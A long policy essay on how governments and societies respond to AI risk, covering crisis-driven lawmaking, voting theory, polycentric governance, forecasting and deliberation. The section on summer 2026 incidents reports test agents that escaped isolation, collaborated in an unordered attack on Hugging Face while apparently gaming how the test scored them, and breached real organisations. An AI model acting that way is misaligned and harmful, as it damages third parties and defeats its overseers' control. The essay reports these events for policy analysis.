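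COVID-19 met few of these conditions. Governments disputed where the virus came from, competed for vaccines and blamed each other, and the World Health Organization (WHO) had no enforcement powers. The WHO declared an emergency in January 2020. Its members started negotiating a pandemic agreement in early 2022, missed their deadline of May 2024 and adopted a text in May 2025, more than five years after the declaration. By then the United States had announced its withdrawal from the WHO, and it took no part.

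The agreement explicitly denies the WHO any power to order lockdowns or vaccinations. Under its most important bargain, countries would quickly share samples of dangerous pathogens, and manufacturers would in return set aside some of their vaccines for the WHO to distribute. Members left the details to an annex they had yet to negotiate, and countries could not start ratifying the agreement without it. Wilkinson and colleagues judge that much of the critical guidance, including on fair access to vaccines, is missing or not binding. The WHO's members moved a little faster when they could build on an existing treaty. They amended the International Health Regulations in June 2024, a year before they adopted the new agreement.

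Three cases can suggest what makes a crisis productive but can't establish it, especially since the financial crisis and COVID-19 differed in so many ways. Global rules don't always require a crisis, however. In 1959, twelve countries agreed to keep Antarctica free of military bases, and in 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to put nuclear weapons in orbit. Neither agreement followed a disaster in Antarctica or in space, though both were easier to reach because nobody yet had much to give up.

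### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of about 1,200 AI agents that it believed were isolated. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. METR published these figures in August in "Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...", which concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test scored them. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

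On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests (Anadolu Agency, "Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests", July 2026). OpenAI's agents also probed US government websites over the summer, according to the Associated Press's "OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites..." (September 2026).

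Fortune (2026) reports that in June, before the incidents, Trump ordered a voluntary system for officials to examine frontier models before release, and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed it. After the incidents, Republican senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI. But in September, Trump said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong, smart president.

On 29 September, 11 weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Trump's safety accord says it's 'super intelligence', not AI* lists its four layers of protection:

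- controls to monitor models in training and in use, partly to stop them from hacking other systems
- an internal team to check that those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of each company's board to review the results

Trump called the one-page accord "morally binding", but it has no penalties and each company will choose its own auditor. The accord leaves open that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). In October, Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The report would be due around the start of February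 2027.

On 3 December the White House set dates for the accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. They are to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, and aim for their board committees to meet by then. If they meet these dates, outside auditors will have started work less than six months after the attack, far sooner than a law could have required. But a company that misses a date may be embarrassed and will face no other penalty.

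It is hard to know how much of this response the incidents caused. The election was five weeks away, and a Quinnipiac University poll cited in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* found that 71% of people wanted stricter AI guardrails. Anthropic and OpenAI had also promised two weeks earlier to accept outside evaluators. The Federal Trade Commission confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating several AI companies, but Axios's "FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety" (September 2026) reports that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack.

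Congress has done less. In November, more than two dozen House members from both parties formed a caucus to investigate the causes of AI failures, and Trahan's revised bill would expand incident reporting. Neither house had passed such a bill by early December. A scandal over Nvidia and a customer suspected of helping China to get restricted chips seems to have had a more immediate effect. Within weeks, members of both parties were trying to add chip export controls to the annual defence bill, with support from House party leaders. Several bills on chip exports were already before Congress, so supporters had proposals ready when the scandal broke, which they need under Kingdon's theory.

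The summer's incidents are a poor test of the effect a serious warning shot would have, because they caused financial losses and embarrassment but apparently no deaths. They were also open to different interpretations. Someone who already feared losing control of AI could point to hundreds of agents cooperating in an attack that nobody had ordered, while a sceptic could blame careless testing and recommend better isolation. The facts partly support both views, but the accord fits the sceptic's better, since it calls for each company to tighten its own procedures.

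### The risks of relying on a crisis

A society that waits for a warning shot is relying on the warning coming before the disaster, on people responding well, and on having enough time to respond. Suppose that each year there is a 30% chance of a warning shot and a 5% chance of an irreversible disaster, and that the two never happen in the same year. The warning then comes first about 86% of the time. If half of all warnings lead to an adequate law, and that law takes three years during which the 5% annual risk continues, the chance of getting the law before a disaster is 0.86 × 0.5 × 0.86, or about 37%.

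These numbers are invented, but they illustrate where preparation would do the most good. Passing the law in one year instead of three would raise the chance only to about 41%. Raising the share of warnings that lead to an adequate law from half to 80% would raise it to about 59%. Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to prepare by drafting treaties in advance and giving public AI safety institutes a formal role in emergencies. For example, countries had a full draft of a 2016 agreement to phase down some refrigerant gases years before they were politically ready to adopt it.

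An AI crisis may divide countries, as COVID-19 did, rather than lead them to cooperate, as the 2008 financial crisis did. If an AI system built in one country damaged another's power grid, the damaged country might suspect an attack, and the developer's government might refuse to let foreign inspectors examine the model. Both countries would then have a reason to build more capable AI for defence. An accident that hurt several powers equally would be easier to respond to, but governments can't count on the first crisis being of that kind.

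Governments in a crisis can also act quickly and badly. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that poorer countries had little say in the banking rules written after 2008, although the crisis had hurt them too. Officials may deal with the danger they have just seen and neglect a worse one, or keep emergency powers long after the emergency. The US Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 2001, and some of its temporary surveillance powers lasted until 2020.

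A series of minor incidents may not serve as a warning either. People can get used to them, especially if companies seem to fix each problem within a few weeks. In the Nottingham experiment, repeated losses did not make free-riders pay more. AI incidents might have more effect by changing what people believe, but only if companies disclose them. Federal law still doesn't require AI developers in general to report such incidents, so much of what the public learned about the attacks of 2026 came from companies that chose to publish it.

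## When disagreement and many decision-makers help

A government that is slow to respond to a danger is also slow to act on a false alarm. Several bodies of research suggest that societies judge better and recover from more of their mistakes when many people decide separately. Other critics doubt that AI will change fast enough to overwhelm existing institutions. Each of these arguments gives reason for confidence in some steps of the response to AI, but little reason for confidence in the others.

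### Majorities and experts

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved that a majority can be much more reliable than its members. Suppose 101 people vote on whether an AI system is safe to release, and each has a 60% chance of being right, independently of the others. On average about 61 of them will be right. That number seldom falls below the 51 needed for a majority, so the majority is right about 98% of the time.

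Majority voting can also make a group less accurate. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time, and the group would do better to let one member decide. Voters may be wrong more often than right on questions about compound growth, because most people underestimate it. For example, something that doubles every four months will grow 64-fold in two years, but a large group voting on whether it will grow more than 40-fold would probably say no.

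*Jury Theorems* (2021), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that a secret ballot doesn't guarantee independence, because voters who never meet may still rely on the same evidence and methods. Suppose the published evidence about an AI system is sound 80% of the time, and each voter then has a 65% chance of being right. The other 20% of the time the evidence is misleading, and each voter's chance falls to 40%. Each voter is still right 60% of the time, but the majority of 101 is now right only about 80% of the time. A million voters would do no better, because the same misleading evidence would still lead most of them to the wrong answer.

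Some copying is harmless. *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato, 2017) proves that a suitable voting rule still finds the right answer in a very large population, as long as the average covariance between voters (roughly, how far they tend to be right or wrong together) becomes small as the population grows. That condition is met when people copy only a few friends, but not when they all depend on one company's test results or ask the same chatbot.

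Condorcet's theorem therefore supports the first two steps of a response, noticing a danger and agreeing that it is real, when people have separate sources of information. It does not cover the later steps, since a developer can release a system that most people correctly believe is dangerous. It also applies only to questions with a right answer, and there may be no right answer to how much risk to accept in return for better medicine.

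### Diverse groups and able ones

Condorcet's voters all have the same ability. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, considered people who approach a problem in different ways. They simulated problem-solvers looking for high values on a ring of 2,000 points, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Every solver had three step lengths between 1 and 12. It moved ahead by one of them whenever that led to a higher value, and stopped when none did. In a team, each solver started where the previous one had stopped.

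In a simulation by Hong and Page, teams of the ten best solvers averaged 92.6, while teams of ten picked at random averaged 94.5. The best solvers used similar step lengths, so they got stuck in the same places. Hong and Page concluded that "diversity trumps ability" and published a theorem giving conditions under which it does.

*Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) gives a small example of the mechanism. There are four possible answers, A, B, C and D, and D is the best. The best solver can improve A to B and C to D, but can't improve B. A weaker solver can only improve B to C. Two copies of the best solver that start at A will stop at B, but the best solver and the weaker one together will reach D.

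The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), argued that Hong and Page's theorem is false as stated and trivial once corrected. It assumes that the best solver sometimes fails, that the whole pool working together always succeeds, and that copies of one solver do no better than a single copy. She gives the example of six job applicants who can be cloned. Fifty clones picked at random from 10,000 will probably include all six applicants, while the best fifty will probably all be copies of the best applicant and so will do worse. Employers don't choose staff this way. Thompson also found that teams chosen for maximum diversity, by Hong and Page's measure, did worse than typical random teams. She attributed the simulation's result to randomness.

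Defenders accept the correction but not her other objections. In *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017), Daniel Kuehn calls her objections incorrect, misleading or irrelevant, though he values her point about randomness. In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019), Grim, Singer and colleagues repeated the simulation with teams of nine, and the random team won 97.6% of the time. They found that Hong and Page's measure of diversity was poor. Teams picked to cover as many different step lengths as possible beat random teams, which suggests that variety helps.

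Grim and colleagues also found where the result fails. On a completely random ring, a solver that did well on one problem did no better than others on the next, so the "best" solvers were just the luckiest. When neighbouring points had similar values, skill carried over, and teams of the best solvers usually won. Random teams did better again when solvers had a wider choice of step lengths. Ability also had little chance to matter in Hong and Page's original experiment, because in a typical run the best solver scored 87.3 alone and the worst 84.3. Samuli Reijula and Jaakko Kuorikoski, in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* (2022), conclude that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that these models can't reliably show when.

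This modest version is still useful for AI safety. Testers who all attack a model in the same way will miss the same flaws, so a company should probably add someone with an unusual method before it adds a tenth person with the usual one. Here too, diversity helps people notice dangers. But unlike Hong and Page's solvers, who have one goal, share everything they find and never make a solution worse, AI developers compete and keep secrets, and a single developer can do serious harm by acting alone.

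### Ostrom's overlapping authorities

Elinor Ostrom's studies of Swiss pastures and Spanish canals showed that communities can manage shared resources. She also studied how multiple authorities can govern the same area. In 1961 her husband Vincent Ostrom and two colleagues described American cities with many independent local governments as "polycentric", meaning they had several centres of decision. Reformers at the time wanted to merge these governments for efficiency.

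In the early 1970s Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues tested this idea by comparing small suburban police forces around Indianapolis with the large city force in similar neighbourhoods. Residents served by the small forces reported being victims of crime less often and rated their police more highly. Studies in other cities found similar results for everyday work such as patrols, although larger organisations had an advantage in specialised services such as crime laboratories.

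Her early work in Los Angeles involved a harder problem. So many cities and companies were pumping water from the West Basin that seawater was seeping in. Three of the water producers sued the rest in 1945, and the pumpers used the court case to share information, negotiate limits and pay for a neutral official to measure what each of them took. They designed most of the rules themselves but needed a court to enforce them, and the final judgment in 1961 also bound those who had refused to sign.

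Ostrom argued that overlapping authorities can try different rules and copy what works, and that when one authority fails, another may step in. In 2009 she applied this to climate change, urging cities and regions to act without waiting for a global treaty. AI policy already works partly this way, since American states have passed their own laws and can learn from each other's results. Even within the federal government, Congress could get round a presidential veto by adding AI provisions to bills that have to pass, as Wiblin suggests in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* (2026).

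The theory fits frontier AI less well. Los Angeles had 16 years to settle its dispute, and an official could read the pumpers' meters. AI develops much faster, and outsiders have no comparable way to measure what developers are training. In a 1999 article in *Science*, Ostrom and four colleagues warned that global problems are harder than local ones because change is faster, agreement usually needs every country's consent, and there is only one planet to experiment on. A state that adopts a poor law on AI in hiring can copy a better one the next year, but copying a better law cannot undo a disaster that has already spread everywhere.

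Polycentric government therefore helps most with getting people to contribute and enforcing rules, when the harm is local enough for people to see who is causing it. It does little to make agreement between rival powers easier.

### The dangers of unified control

If one authority controlled advanced AI, as some people think it should, its mistakes would bind everyone. In 1948 the Soviet leadership backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics, and Soviet institutes largely abandoned the subject until the mid-1960s. Biologists in the West carried on, so only part of the world lost a generation of research.

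Suppose ten governments each have an independent 10% chance of choosing a disastrous AI policy. A single authority with the same chance of error would bring disaster to all ten countries 10% of the time. If the governments decide separately and each disaster stays in the country that caused it, all ten countries suffer disaster only once in ten billion times. But if any one disaster would ruin every country, separate decisions lead to ruin about 65% of the time, and the single authority is much safer. So the best arrangement depends on whether the harm would stay within one country, as with a bad rule on medical software, or spread to others, as with an AI system that copies itself across the internet.

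A bad global regime might also last. In a 2008 chapter, "The Totalitarian Threat", the economist Bryan Caplan argued that totalitarian governments have been vulnerable to changes of leader and to comparison with freer, richer neighbours. A world government would have no neighbours, and better surveillance could help it choose loyal successors. A regime with a 2% chance of falling each year lasts 50 years on average, and if technology cut that chance to 0.1%, the average would rise to 1,000 years.

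Nobody has tested this on a world scale, but a recent dispute in the United States shows how a government can use its power over AI companies. Dean Ball, who helped to write the Trump administration's AI plan, described it to Yascha Mounk in *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI* (2026). Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon restricted the use of its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance and for weapons that kill without human intervention. When the company refused to drop those limits, the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk, a label usually reserved for companies such as China's Huawei. The staff of a state-owned AI project would have found it much harder to refuse than Anthropic did.

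In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, then lifted the restrictions within weeks, after informal talks. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) cites legal scholars who consider this kind of regulation by the president less transparent, accountable and stable than ordinary law.

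None of this is a case for leaving AI alone. Ball, in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* (2026), opposes nationalisation and a single licensing agency as too great a concentration of power, but also thinks laissez-faire is unlikely to work. Leicht, in *Locked Down* (2026), expects governments to take more control of AI regardless of what anyone argues, and wants security measures that distribute some of the power. States can also agree on limits without creating a world government, as they did in the Montreal Protocol.

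The argument against unified control is mainly a warning about enforcement, the last step, because an enforcer may be wrong or abuse its power. Keeping several decision-makers also preserves the chance to try again if the first attempt fails. But it doesn't help rivals reach an agreement in the first place, and it helps little with dangers that allow no second attempt.

### AI as a normal technology

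*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, is the best-known challenge to the premise that AI will advance faster than society can adapt. They call AI "normal" because they consider it comparable to electricity or the internet, which took decades to change the world. New methods can appear quickly, but companies need time to build products, reorganise their work and satisfy regulators. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to remain in control of AI, and controlling it to become a growing share of human work.

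"AI as Normal Technology" argues that governments should reduce uncertainty and build resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm. It warns that drastic measures designed for superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology, for instance by adding to inequality.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI will be adopted slowly, every step of the response becomes easier, because lawmakers have time to fail and try again. But slow adoption doesn't protect against misuse, because an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI, as they acknowledge in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026). They rely instead on defenders gaining as much from AI as attackers do, and on society becoming more resilient. The journalist Derek Thompson, to whom they were replying, accepts in *The Big Question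 Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) that AI's economic effects have looked normal so far, but he worries about dangerous abilities that surprise even developers. The summer's attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is closer to what he fears.

Narayanan and Kapoor's remedy, resilience, also depends on the institutions whose weakness is in question. The May essay blames a rigid federal government for the lack of investment in resilience, and warns that policymakers who neglect it may be forced into harsher and less effective measures. Narayanan and Kapoor reject much of the alarm about AI but agree that governments underinvest in protection.

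Narayanan's most recent statement narrows the disagreement further. In September 2026 Anthropic published a chart of how much of its research is led by AI, and Narayanan replied that this didn't imply an intelligence explosion. He noted that AI already writes nearly all the code at many software companies, but they still need people and release products only moderately faster. He expects humans to keep doing the work that is hard to specify, and he considers this bottleneck essential for staying in control. This could change if AI improves itself in a closed loop with no people involved, and he thinks such loops are a better target for regulation than the amount of computing power a developer uses.

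The remaining question is how close such a loop is. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), the computer scientist Cal Newport says nobody knows how to build superintelligence and many key innovations are missing. Alexander Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, has warned that forthcoming models could automate AI research and improve themselves, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026). Wang has better access than Newport to unpublished systems, but also an interest in making them sound powerful. The forum post *ai is not normal technology* (2026) attributes the popularity of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay mainly to people wanting it to be true. That may explain some of its popularity, but it doesn't show that the essay is wrong.

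### Attention to present harms

Others object that talk of civilisational risk distracts from the harm AI is already doing. Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, complain that some advocates multiply a small chance of extinction by a vast number of future people, so that almost any probability outweighs discrimination or poor working conditions today. They add that companies can look responsible by worrying about the far future, which requires nothing of them now. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026) reports the linguist Emily Bender's related complaint that journalists treat people in the industry as the experts and dismiss outside critics as sceptics.

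There is only weak evidence that concern about existential risk from AI crowds out concern about its immediate harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern. However, the experiments measured opinions, and the two concerns could still compete for a legislature's or charity's limited time and money.

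Müller and Spielkamp take long-term risks seriously and suggest a route to catastrophe that resembles the fragility claim. Human rights violations could erode democracy, which could leave societies unable to coordinate against larger threats. Measures against present harms could also strengthen the response to future ones. An agency that investigates discriminatory software has staff, legal powers and a habit of demanding records from companies. These would help it notice problems and enforce rules, but a regulator that learns only from past complaints could miss a danger that has not yet harmed anyone.

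### How people behave in disasters

Sociologists who have interviewed disaster survivors since the 1950s have seldom found the panicking crowds usually shown in films. John Drury and colleagues (2009) studied accounts of the July 2005 bombings on London's transport system and found that strangers often helped each other, even though many feared they would die. Selfish behaviour was rare in these accounts, though people may not admit to it. Drury and colleagues think a sense of shared fate turned a crowd of commuters into a group.

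Officials who expect panic can do harm. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, exaggerated reports of violence spread, and the mayor ordered 1,500 police officers to switch from search and rescue to dealing with looting. A government that hides an AI incident to avoid alarming the public could make a similar mistake and lose help that people would have given.

People don't always cooperate, especially when time is short. Bruno Frey and colleagues (2010) compared two shipwrecks. The *Titanic* took more than two and a half hours to sink, and women and children were more likely than men to survive. The *Lusitania* sank in 18 minutes, and young, fit adults had a better chance of surviving. Two ships are weak evidence, and the *Lusitania* listed so badly that the crew could launch few of its lifeboats. But Mikael Elinder and Oscar Erixson (2012) examined 18 shipwrecks and found that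 women usually survived less often than men, and crew more often than passengers. Differences in strength and training may explain part of this, but the pattern doesn't look like general self-sacrifice.

Research on disasters is good evidence that people will contribute once they can see a danger and see others helping. It gives less reason to expect them to act before that point. People in burning buildings often lose time by carrying on as normal or waiting for someone else to move, as the students in Latané and Darley's smoke-filled room did. A dangerous AI system might give the people around it no visible sign of danger, and those who would rush to help after a disaster may not have voted for precautions against it.

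## Which remedies have been tested

People tend to cooperate once they can see a danger, so a remedy has to help them judge the danger, agree about it and make sacrifices to prevent it while it still looks remote. Researchers have tested remedies of all three kinds, though seldom on AI. Many of the tests measured only questionnaire answers, which are weaker evidence than changes in behavior.

### Training people to judge better

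Debiasing training teaches people to recognise and correct cognitive biases. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) found 54 randomised trials of such training among students. Pooling 41 studies, it estimated that training reduced bias by about a quarter of a standard deviation, which means the average trained student did better than about 60% of untrained ones. Every trial had flaws or gaps in its reporting that could have skewed the result.

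A student who does well straight after a lesson on a bias may later forget the lesson, or may not recognise the bias in a new setting. *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* (Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet, 2021) found only 12 adequate studies that tested people at least two weeks later, and only one that tested them on different tasks.

*Debiasing Decisions. Improved Decision Making With A Single Training Intervention* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) found that training people with feedback on their own biases was effective in the laboratory. In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (2019), Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge tried to test whether it also works outside the laboratory. Business students in Paris played a detective video game that gave them this feedback. In a class with no apparent connection to the game, they then had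 to decide whether a racing team should compete on a cold day. The exercise was a disguised version of the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, and students had to compare two graphs to see that the engine would almost certainly fail.

*Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* compared 182 students who had completed the training with 108 who had not yet done so. In an exercise, 58.8% of the trained students chose to race, compared with 72.2% of the untrained students. The trained students' rate was therefore 19% lower, which matches the journal's online abstract, although the 2019 PDF gives 29%. Students picked their own training dates, so the groups weren't random. But the gap was just as clear among those who trained within three days of the exercise, before or after, which makes it unlikely that the gap arose because better students signed up early.

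It is less clear whether the effect lasted. Of the 57 students who had trained six or seven weeks earlier, 63.2% chose to race. Sellier and colleagues point out that this rate is not significantly worse than that of recently trained students. But with so few people, it isn't clearly better than that of untrained students either.

Longer courses may do more. Bishop, Feltz and Conway (2026), in *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases*, studied 397 American undergraduates, some of whom spent a semester practising five rules of reasoning. These students learned each rule as a jingle, such as "Causal arguments have holes if they don't have controls". Compared with students in other philosophy classes, they improved by more than 0.8 standard deviations on four of the five rules, and the improvement was still there 16 months later. They did not learn the fifth rule, which warns against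 expecting luck to even out. Students had chosen their own classes, so motivation may explain part of the difference.

Officials' judgement matters most for AI policy, and one study has tested training on people like them. Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, recruited more than half the analysts who assess national risks for one European government. Forty minutes of training made 56 analysts less prone to look only for evidence that supported their first guess, and it helped 116 students by a similar amount. The researchers retested everyone the same day and had no untrained group for comparison, so some of the gain may have come from practice. After training, the analysts still gave biased answers to more than a third of the questions on average, and still thought they were less biased than other people.

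None of these studies concerned decisions about AI. Davies and Roy-Stang suggest measures that would take little effort and would not depend on anyone remembering a lesson, such as making developers list many possible harms before choosing which to work on, or giving each board member the same options in a different order. These are reasonable ideas, but nobody has yet shown that they improve AI safety decisions.

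### Forecasting tournaments

Forecasts can be scored for accuracy, which makes it easier to tell whether training works. From 2011 to 2015, American intelligence agencies sponsored forecasting tournaments on questions such as whether Russia would test a long-range missile by a given date. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, randomly assigned some participants to less than an hour of training. It taught them, for example, to start from how often similar events had happened before. In each of the four years, the trained group scored 6% to 11% better than the untrained group.

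The tournaments used the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the forecast probabilities and what happened, so lower is better. Someone who gives 70% to an event that then occurs scores 0.3² + 0.3², or 0.18. A 10% improvement on that score would match a forecast of 71.5%. This is a small gain on any one question, but it took under an hour's work and lasted through tournaments of about nine months.

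Forecasting skill has been less useful on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the first 38 questions to resolve from the institute's 2022 tournament, which had 169 participants. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and specialists had given 24.6%. Across all subjects, individual forecasters failed to beat a formula that continued the existing trend. Combining their forecasts helped a lot, but even the median forecast did not clearly beat the formula.

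The institute also found that the most accurate participants didn't hold distinctive views about human extinction. A government therefore can't settle the argument about long-term AI risk by asking whoever has the best record on short-term questions.

### AI forecasters in 2026

The forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported in February 2026 that professional forecasters were still ahead of AI systems, and projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027. Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* projected that AI would catch up with superforecasters on a test called ForecastBench in November 2026. In July, four months before the projected date, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

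That claim has large caveats. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the institute last collected human forecasts in 2024, from people working mostly alone, although superforecasters do better in teams. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' services, but the institute also acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable with time and plans to collect new human forecasts.

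Good Judgment also suspects AI systems of copying market prices. For some questions, ForecastBench shows them the current price on a prediction market, where people bet on outcomes, and one older model's forecasts had matched those prices almost perfectly. In a forum post, *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculates that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August had clearly beaten the price it was given. The superforecasters' median forecast hadn't either, so this part of the test may reveal little about the skill of the AI systems or the superforecasters. Similarly, on a harder test in *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a system that had matched superforecasters on ForecastBench did worse than the market.

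Live contests avoid the problem of old human forecasts. *AI forecasting in 2026* lists four quarterly contests up to mid-2025 in which professionals outscored the bots, by a wider margin in the last than in the first. But AI systems came first, second and fifth in the Metaculus Cup that finished in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), written by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches. The best AI systems now seem to be roughly as good as the best people on short-term questions.

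Policymakers usually need answers to other kinds of question, such as conditional questions, which ask what would follow if something else happened. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems had done significantly worse on these about a year earlier. Even a correct answer can mislead. For example, serious accidents may be more likely in the year after Congress passes a strict AI law, but only because a run of accidents persuaded Congress to act. To avoid this problem, researchers are testing AI forecasters on a computer strategy game, which they can replay from the same point with one decision changed.

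AI forecasters, like human ones, underestimate AI progress. One example the same essay cites is a summer 2026 forecast of a 5% chance that AI would solve one of mathematics' Millennium Problems that year. Experts told its author that instructing a system to assume fast progress doesn't help, because the system raises all its AI estimates without working out what would follow.

Better forecasts also have to inform decisions. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that one forecasting company has worked for the British government and that traders already use its forecasts. This shows demand for the forecasts, but it isn't evidence that they improve government decisions.

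### Bringing divided citizens together

Accurate forecasts won't help much if each party trusts different forecasters. The political scientist James Fishkin devised the deliberative poll, in which a random sample of citizens answers a survey, reads balanced briefings, discusses them in moderated groups, questions experts and answers the survey again.

In September 2019 Fishkin and colleagues brought more than 500 American voters to Texas for a long weekend called "America in One Room". Among Republican participants, support for making undocumented immigrants leave before they could apply to return fell from 79% to 40%. Among Democrats, support for giving every newborn a government savings bond fell from 62% to 21%. A control group that stayed at home did not shift comparably. A year later, according to a 2024 paper by Fishkin and colleagues, participants were more politically engaged than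 the control group and reported voting differently from it. That is unusually good evidence of a lasting effect, though something other than the arguments they heard may have changed the participants, such as being flown to a hotel and treated as important.

The mix of people in a discussion affects its outcome. When David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie (2007) had Colorado residents discuss politics only with like-minded neighbours, liberals and conservatives ended up further apart. A company's internal debate about AI risk could have the same effect if its staff already think alike.

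Organisers have already used these methods for questions about AI. In 2023 Meta and Fishkin's laboratory held a deliberative poll about chatbots with some 1,500 people in four countries. In early 2024 the Belgian government asked 60 randomly chosen residents to spend three weekends drawing up recommendations on AI for the European Union. Both exercises showed that ordinary people can discuss AI sensibly, but neither required anyone to act on the results.

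Citizens' assemblies have influenced national policy when politicians had agreed in advance on what would happen to their recommendations. Ireland's assembly recommended legalising abortion in 2017, a parliamentary committee took up its proposals, and voters approved the change in a 2018 referendum. France's president promised to pass on nearly all of a climate assembly's 149 proposals "without filter", but many became law only in a weaker form or not at all.

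### An AI mediator

Assemblies are expensive, and a facilitator can listen to only a limited number of people. In "AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation" (2024), Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether a language model could do part of the facilitator's job. Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a question about British politics. The system drafted several statements the group might endorse, predicted how each member would rank them, and put forward the ones likely to win the widest support. Members criticised the winning draft, and the system revised it.

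Across studies with 5,734 participants, people preferred the AI's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time. The human mediators were paid participants, not professionals. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points, and results were similar with a representative sample of the British public.

The participants never spoke to each other, and the system did not check their facts, so a group could agree on a statement that was clear and fair but false. Agreeing with a paragraph is also much easier than making a sacrifice. In an independent experiment with a less ambitious tool, Lisa Argyle and colleagues (2023) gave Americans who disagreed about gun control an AI assistant that suggested more considerate wording. It had a more limited effect, improving their conversations without changing their views on policy. That may be the better result in a dispute over values, where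 people can treat each other decently without either side giving way.

### Giving future people a voice

In 2015 Wales passed a law requiring public bodies to consider the long term, and created a commissioner for future generations to advise them. The commissioner has no veto, but can review a public body's conduct and make recommendations, which the body must follow unless it has a good reason not to.

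Supporters of Wales's Well-being of Future Generations Act often cite the Welsh government's 2019 decision to cancel a £1.4 billion motorway, which the first future generations commissioner, Sophie Howe, had opposed. The decision went against a planning inspector's advice, but the First Minister gave the motorway's cost and environmental damage as his reasons, so it is hard to say how much Howe's opposition mattered. In a case about a school closure the same year, a judge described the Act as "deliberately vague, general and aspirational". Governments can also end or weaken such posts. Israel let its commission for future generations lapse after one five-year term, and Hungary reduced its independent commissioner to a deputy ombudsman.

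Finland's parliament has had a Committee for the Future since 1993. Its 17 members respond to the government's long-term report once in each parliamentary term and study new technologies, including AI, but they seldom handle bills. Because members also sit on other committees, what they learn may influence legislation there. This influence is hard to measure because no one can observe what parliament would have done without the committee.

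The Japanese economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo and colleagues have tested a related idea, Future Design, in experiments. In a 2017 study led by Yoshio Kamijo, groups of three chose between an option that paid them more and one that left more for later groups. Only 28% of groups chose the sustainable option, but 60% did when one member was assigned to speak for the later groups. Participants played for real money, so this is evidence about behaviour, although the sums were small and the choice took minutes.

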